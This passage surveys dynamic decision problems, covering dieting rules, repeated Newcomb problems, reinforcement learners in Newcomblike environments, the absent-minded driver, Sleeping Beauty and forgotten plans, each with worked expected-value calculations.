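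A gentler rule is reconsideration-proof. Each day she may eat half as much as she ate the day before, starting from nothing. If she follows the rule from the start, she never eats cake. If she lapses and eats a whole slice, she will eat half a slice the next day and a quarter the day after. What she expects to eat later exactly cancels the pleasure of the slice, so the lapse is worth 0. The next day, following the rule and starting afresh are both worth 0, so she has nothing to gain by wiping out the lapse. Nozawa's calculation shows that no reconsideration-proof plan can do better than 0 here. The rule's weakness is that it leaves her indifferent between lapsing and abstaining.

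Under Kocherlakota's conditions, each of the agent's selves may judge the rest of the plan by her own preferences, so no self's preferences are ranked above another's. Spohn would ask whether the agent trusts today's preferences more than tomorrow's, and would use the answer to evaluate what she does tomorrow.

### The price of being able to start again

The obvious objection to Kocherlakota's conditions is that they destroy useful threats. Suppose the cake comes only in whole slices, so the gentler rule is no longer available. If the woman can start afresh whenever she likes, she can't keep to a diet at all, because each day she will eat a slice and put off the diet until tomorrow. The only plan that passes is to eat a slice every day, at a value of −2. The strict rule would have given her 0. She would be better off on every single day if she couldn't forgive herself. (She could restore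 the gentler rule by tossing a coin for a whole slice instead of eating half of one.)

One can reply that the conditions describe what she can expect from a later self who understands her situation, and don't advise her to start afresh. The strict rule works only if she will believe, after one lapse, that she can never diet again. A real dieter might reasonably infer this, since a lapse can be evidence of a weak will. Her prospects would then really be worse, and deciding to start afresh wouldn't improve them. But the woman in the example learns nothing about herself from a lapse, so this belief would just be part of the rule.

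A resolute chooser would not need the threat, because she could just keep to the diet. But to be resolute, she must be able to disregard what she would now prefer to do, and if she can restart her plan at will, she always has an excuse to act on that preference.

Many plans also change the situation they apply to. Someone who saves for retirement faces a different problem each year because she has more or less money than before. Bassetto, Huo and Ríos-Rull (2018), in *Organizational Equilibrium with Capital*, propose a related concept for such cases and apply it to a model of economic growth. In their account, agents may ignore what has happened and restart the plan, or wait for a later agent to begin it, as when someone decides to start a diet on Monday.

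### Newcomb's problem again and again

Christoph Schmidt-Petri argued in 2005 that a player should take both boxes if she faces Newcomb's problem once, but only one if she will face it an indefinite number of times. He relied on the similarity between Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, with one-boxing corresponding to cooperation.

His conclusion is easy to defend if the predictor bases his prediction on her past choices. Suppose the predictor puts the million in the opaque box whenever she took one box in the previous round. Taking both boxes now gains her $1,000 but costs her $1,000,000 in the next round, so she should take one box as long as d is at least 0.001. If she lapses, she can restore the million, as Bob did, by taking only the empty box for one round. A causal decision theorist can agree, because her act now causes the later prediction, and doesn't need Spohn's law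 of utility change, which Spohn hoped to extend to repeated Newcomb problems.

Her best choice is less clear if the predictor scans her brain before each round and ignores her record. Her choice then affects later predictions only if it changes what she is like. Even a slight increase in her tendency to take both boxes may be enough reason to take only one. With d at 0.9, she should take one box if taking both would reduce her chance of the next million by more than about 0.11 percentage points. If her character is fixed, the rounds have no effect on each other, and a causal theorist will take both boxes every time. Repetition therefore supports one-boxing only where the predictor can respond to what she does. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bob responds because he has something to gain, but the predictor has no payoffs of his own.

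### Learning from the results

An agent who plays many times might also stop reasoning about the problem and learn from experience. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied programs that learn this way. A value-based learner estimates the reward that follows each act, updates its estimates after every trial, and increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate. Its policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each act.

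In this version of Newcomb's problem, the environment depends on the learner's policy. If the learner takes one box with probability q, the opaque box is full with probability q. A full opaque box is worth 10, and the clear box is worth 5.

| Probability of taking one box | Average reward after taking one box | Average reward after taking both | Average reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
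| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to take one box every time. But whatever the learner's policy, it gets 5 more when it takes both boxes. As long as it sometimes tries each act, its estimates will reflect this difference, and it will take both boxes more often until it ends up with 5.

Bell and colleagues proved that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, provided that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down and that in the limit it takes only acts with the highest estimates. A policy is ratifiable if every act the learner takes under it is best, given that the learner has that policy. Ratifiability resembles the test that Schwarz and some other causal theorists apply to a decision. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that stops exploring can stay with one box, but only because it never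 finds out how much it would get by taking both.

A learner may also never settle. In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted the agent's policy and waits in the city where he expects to find her. Her best policy is to choose between Damascus and Aleppo with equal probability. One common kind of learner nearly always takes the act with the highest estimate, so it can't settle on an even mixture and its policy keeps changing. Bell and colleagues also simulated a game of rock, paper, scissors in which a loss costs 10 and a win gains only 1, against an opponent with the same policy as the learner. The learners moved from one choice to the next in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjectured that the learners would never settle, but couldn't prove it.

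Self-driving cars illustrate the practical problem. If a company tests careful driving on randomly chosen days, other drivers don't know which days those are, and careful driving does well. Once people learn that the cars are always careful, they start cutting in front of them. Giving way may still be the best response in each encounter, even though the company would do better if its cars had a reputation for refusing to give way.

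The theorem depends on what the predictor responds to. If he predicts each act with a fixed accuracy of 99 per cent, and the learner can't randomise in a way he fails to predict, one-boxing has a much higher average reward and the same kind of learner will choose it. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for computer programs, whose probabilities an observer may know even when their individual choices are unpredictable.

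The result also depends on whether the learner assigns values to acts or to whole policies. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work on learners that estimate the values of whole policies and usually come to adopt the one with the highest evidential expected utility. In the table, such a learner would compare 10 with 5 and take one box. The learner that values acts in effect carries out one of Greene's two experiments, varying the act while the policy stays nearly constant, and the learner that values policies carries out the other, varying the policy. More trials will reduce each learner's uncertainty about its own answer but won't bring the two answers closer together.

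## When the agent does not know which of its situations it is in

Most of the agents discussed so far knew which of their situations they had reached. Ann may not know how many rounds are left, but she knows how many she has played. But someone who wakes up on a train may know the whole timetable and still not know whether she has passed her station. She lacks a self-locating belief, which is a belief about where or when one is in the world rather than about what the world is like.

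Spohn's theory, in which each decision situation contains the ones that might follow it, has trouble with an agent who doesn't know which situation she is in. If two successive situations seem exactly alike to her, she can't plan a different act for each. She also can't use backward induction, because settling the later choice settles the earlier one too.

### The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man sitting in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the motorway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he can't turn back and will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows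 this, and he can't leave himself reminders.

If he has to choose between always leaving and always driving on, he should drive on and get 1. But when he reaches an exit, he knows that his plan takes him past both, so he is 50 per cent confident that this is the second. Leaving now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. But if he is disposed to leave for this reason, he would have left at the first exit. So he must be at the first exit now, where he should drive on.

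He can do better by leaving the choice to chance. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his plan is worth

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 + (1 − p) × 0 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3.

Suppose he adopts this plan and reaches an exit. Over many such journeys, he would see the first exit every time and the second exit two times in three, so three out of every five exits he saw would be first exits. His credence that he is at the first exit should therefore be 3/5. He now reconsiders p. From the first exit, a plan is worth 4p − 3p², as before. From the second, it is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p. Altogether, it seems to be worth

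3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This is highest when p, the probability of driving on, is 1/3. That seems to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for his original plan. But if he made this change at every exit, he would average 4 × 1/3 − 3 × 1/9 = 1 per journey, the same as if he never left the motorway.

The change would also outdate his credence, because a driver who drives on with probability 1/3 is at the first exit three times out of four. If he keeps adjusting the plan and the credence to each other, he ends up driving on with probability 4/9, which averages about 1.19 per journey, still less than 4/3.

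The driver's tastes haven't changed, and he was certain in the bar that he would see an exit. Yet at the exit he values even his original plan at 1.6, up from 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein quote Grove and Halpern, who pointed out that he would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the journey while in the bar, but would refuse it at the exit.

### Holding the other exit fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the driver's considerations in the bar and at the exit differ but don't conflict. On their view, the calculation that recommends 1/3 overstates his control, because a driver at one exit can determine only what he does there. He should assume that he will use, or has used, his original plan at the other.

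Let q be the probability that he drives on at the other exit, and p the probability he is choosing now. If he is at the first exit, he goes on with probability p and can then expect q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4 = 4 − 3q. If he is at the second, he can expect 4 − 3p. When q is 2/3, his credence that he is at the first exit is 3/5, and his choice is worth

3/5 × p × 2 + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.2p + 1.6 − 1.2p = 1.6

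The terms with p cancel, so leaving, driving on and any mixture of the two are equally good, and he has no reason to depart from the plan. For any other q, his credence that he is at the first exit is 1/(1 + q), and the value changes with p in proportion to 4 − 6q. He should drive on for certain if q is below 2/3 and leave for certain if it is above 2/3, so only 2/3 passes the test. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) reaches a similar diagnosis by a different analysis, concluding that the change in the driver's evaluation gives him no reason to go back on his plan.

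The driver therefore doesn't need to pay anyone in the bar to control his later choice. But the test only permits the plan and does not require it, because at an exit he would be just as happy to leave without tossing anything.

The test can also permit a bad plan. Suppose someone has to put a key in a drawer or a safe, will later forget which she chose, and will then have time to look in only one. Finding the key is worth 2 to her if it was in the safe and 1 if it was in the drawer. The plan to put the key in the drawer and look there passes, since changing either choice alone would get her nothing. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example with the same structure. Aumann and his co-authors accept that an absent-minded agent can coordinate her choices only at the planning stage.

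If the driver can't randomise, no plan passes the test. If he assumes that he drives on at the other exit, he should leave at this one, and if he assumes that he leaves at the other, he should drive on. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a forum post with the same title as the paper, Wei Dai counts this against the test, because driving on is still clearly the best plan to make in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, think the puzzle is at full strength in this version, and see no reason a rational driver must have a randomising device.

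Piccione and Rubinstein also doubt that a driver has to regard his choice at the other exit as fixed. Aumann and his co-authors had suggested that only wizardry would let him control what he does at an exit where he isn't. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it is just as mysterious for him to assume that changing his mind now has no bearing on what he will do in identical circumstances a few miles later. They find both assumptions appealing but think neither is valid in every case.

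One of their variants gives the driver control over the later exit. A computer program chooses for him, driving on with probability 2/3. At each exit, he may keep the program or replace it for the rest of the journey with one that uses another probability, such as 1/3. Whichever he expects to do, the other option looks better. If he thinks he would have kept the program at any earlier exit, keeping it is worth 1.6 and replacing it 1.8. If he thinks he would have replaced it, he must be at the first exit, because he would have replaced it there and not faced the choice again at the second. At the first exit, replacing the program is worth only 1, and keeping it is worth more.

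Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues for describing such problems so that no agent makes two choices on the same path that it can't tell apart. The driver then becomes two agents, each equally likely to reach the first exit, and neither controls the other. If both use the same probability, they settle on 2/3. They could also settle on one always leaving and the other always driving on, which gives an average payoff of 2, more than the real driver can achieve. Piccione and Rubinstein say that hardly anyone would think about a drive home in terms of two agents.

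The agreement between plan and test depends on the driver being unable to distinguish the exits at all. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board considers drivers whose information, like that of Geanakoplos's agents, doesn't form a partition. For some of these drivers, the best plan made in advance fails the test at the exit.

### Counting exits or counting journeys

The credence of 3/5 comes from counting exits. The driver could instead count journeys, keeping the probability each journey had in the bar and dividing it equally among that journey's exits. Under the plan of 2/3, a third of his journeys end at the first exit and two thirds include both exits. His credence that he is at the first exit is then 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein use the first method but consider the second reasonable too.

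In *Lost Memories and Useless Coins* (2015), Schwarz argued that the driver's choice depends both on this question and on whether he follows causal or evidential decision theory. A causal driver holds the other exit fixed, as Aumann and his co-authors recommend. An evidential driver treats his choice of p as a sign of what he does at the other exit, and so also as a sign of how likely he is to have passed it. If he counts exits, a choice of p is worth

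(8p − 6p²) ÷ (1 + p)

to him, which is highest at about 0.53. If he counts journeys, it is worth 4p − 3p², exactly as in the bar. The four combinations give these probabilities of driving on:

| | Causal driver | Evidential driver |
|---|---|---|
| Counts exits | 2/3 | About 0.53 |
| Counts journeys | About 0.74 | 2/3 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer have since shown that the agreement in two of these cells extends to every problem of this kind. The best advance plan is always acceptable to a causal agent who counts exits and to an evidential agent who counts journeys. So a theory of self-locating belief and a decision theory have to be judged together here.

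Milano and Perea (2023) defend 0.53 in *Rational updating at the crossroads*. They combine the three possible destinations with two times, which gives six possibilities. A driver who left at the first exit is already on the wrong road by the later time, so seeing an exit rules out one of the six. They therefore reject the usual assumption that the driver learns nothing when he reaches an exit. They also claim that only a driver who follows their solution is safe from a series of bets guaranteed to lose him money.

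A reader of Wei Dai's post had derived the same formula but objected to using it to choose, because it counts a journey past both exits twice, although the driver gets home or to the motel only once. The objection is right when the choice is judged from the bar. Driving on with probability 0.53 averages about 1.28 per journey, so the driver would pay up to about 0.06 in advance for a machine that drove on with probability 2/3 instead. Milano and Perea maintain that their solution is consistent over time despite appearances, but someone who accepts it at the exit still has reason in the bar to want a different policy.

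Milano and Perea also describe a driver who may absent-mindedly drive past an exit without noticing it. Before setting out, he has credences about whether he will miss the first exit, the second, both or neither. If he plans to leave, he gets home if he misses only the first. Suppose the chance of this is 0.3, and the chance that he misses both is 0.1. Planning to leave is then worth 4 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.3, and driving on is worth 1. When he notices an exit, he learns that he won't miss both, and the value of leaving rises to 1.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.33, so he never wants to change his plan. But this driver is inattentive rather than lost, and his situation lacks the feature that made the original puzzling.

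### Sleeping Beauty

Self-locating belief can change an agent's credence about an ordinary fact even when she has no decision to make. On Sunday night, Beauty goes to sleep and researchers toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this. When she wakes up, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

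Elga argued in 2000 that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. If someone told her that it was Monday, she should be 50 per cent confident of heads, since the researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands and could even wait until that night to toss it. So heads on Monday and tails on Monday are equally likely. If someone told her that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday are equally likely too. She should therefore give each of the three possibilities a credence of 1/3. Lewis replied in 2001 that she should stay at 1/2, because she was certain to wake up and has learned nothing relevant to the coin. The drawback of his answer is that on hearing that it is Monday, she should become 2/3 confident of heads, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet.

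If Elga is right, Beauty violates the reflection principle. On Sunday her credence in heads is 1/2, and she is certain that it will be 1/3 when she wakes. This looks like the drug case, in which a foreseeable change of credence showed that something would be wrong with the later self.

Bets suggest a different explanation. Piccione and Rubinstein had already described a problem with the same structure. In Beauty's version, someone offers her a bet each time she wakes, which wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. If her credence in heads is 1/2, each bet seems to be worth 5 cents, so she accepts. But if the coin lands tails, she wakes twice and accepts both times, so she loses 45 cents on average (0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $2). If her credence in heads is 1/3, she declines.

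Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) give a similar example in *The Forgetful Passenger*. The passenger's journey ends at A with probability 1/2, at B with probability 1/4 and at C with probability 1/4. She passes one junction on the way to A and two on the way to B or C, and she can't tell the junctions apart. At each one she can buy a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if she ends up at C. Before she sets out, the expected value of a single ticket is $25 − $30 = −$5. But if she buys one at every junction, she gains $5 on average, because she buys two tickets on the way to B or C and only one on the way to A. At a junction, her credence that she will end up at C should be 1/3, although she has learned nothing new.

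Both credences can therefore be right for different purposes. On Sunday, Beauty can use 1/2 to value a single bet on the coin, and she can also work out that she should decline the bets when she wakes. If the bet counted only on Monday, she should accept it. A waking credence of 1/3 leads to the same choice, because the bet's expected value would be 1/3 × $1.10 − 1/3 × $1 + 1/3 × $0, or about 3 cents.

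However, the bets don't refute a credence of 1/2. An evidential agent with that credence would expect to accept on both days if the coin landed tails, so she would value accepting at −45 cents and decline. Only a causal agent who values each bet separately accepts the offer, as one would expect from the table of drivers.

Beauty's waking standpoint is still inferior in one respect, because she no longer knows what day it is. With a calendar, she could accept the bet on Monday and decline it on Tuesday, for an average gain of 5 cents. In Spohn's terms, her positive counterpart is Beauty with a calendar. She can't make up for the loss by returning to her Sunday credence, because that credence was only about the coin toss, not about how often she would be awake to bet on it.

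In a case adapted from Arntzenius (2003), a fair coin has settled whether a prisoner will go free. If he will, a guard will turn off his light at midnight. At 11.30 the light is on, as he knew it would be, but he has lost track of time and thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that midnight has passed. His credence that he will go free should then be (0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5), or about 0.43. He could foresee this fall from 1/2 early in the evening. Unlike Beauty, he faces the question equally often whichever way the coin landed, so nothing makes up for his losing track of time. He has reasoned correctly, but unless he has a watch, his earlier self has good reason not to let him bet on his release at 11.30.

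### A half-remembered plan

The absent-minded driver knows what he planned but not how much of it he has carried out. Spohn mentions him in connection with the drunk who dimly recalls that he had meant to do something else. Spohn distinguishes two ways this can happen. An agent may remember some or all of her plan but not her reasons, or she may remember much of what she believed and wanted but be unable to work out which plan it supported.

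If only her beliefs have changed, she can treat the remembered plan as evidence. Suppose leaving a party by the back door now seems worth 10 to her, and leaving by the front door 6. She faintly remembers deciding on the front door while sober. If she did, she must have known something against the back door, and she guesses that using it would then be worth 0. If her credence that the memory is accurate is r, the back door has an expected value of 10 × (1 − r), so she should use the front door if r is above 0.4. But she is drunk when she estimates r and guesses what her sober self knew.

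If her desires have also changed, she might remember the plan perfectly and learn from it only what she used to want. She would need to decide whether that earlier standpoint was superior, and Spohn's ranking doesn't cover past standpoints. He requires an agent to recall her own past acts in the superior situations from which she reevaluates her choices, but she isn't in one of those situations.

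Piccione and Rubinstein give an example in which it makes sense to follow a plan without knowing the reasons for it. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still be able to tell them when to fire. Similarly, someone might forget a long report and remember only the conclusion she drew from it. The gunners can rely on the order because they know who gave it and what he could see. But the woman at the party remembers only part of her plan. If she planned while sober to use the front door unless her brother was standing there, and has forgotten the exception, following the part she remembers may lead to what she wanted to avoid.

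The woman can't solve the problem by choosing an updateless policy either. Wei Dai recommends that the driver remember his plan or work it out again at each exit. The driver can work it out again because he still knows the payoffs and the road, but the woman would have to work out her plan from beliefs she has forgotten.
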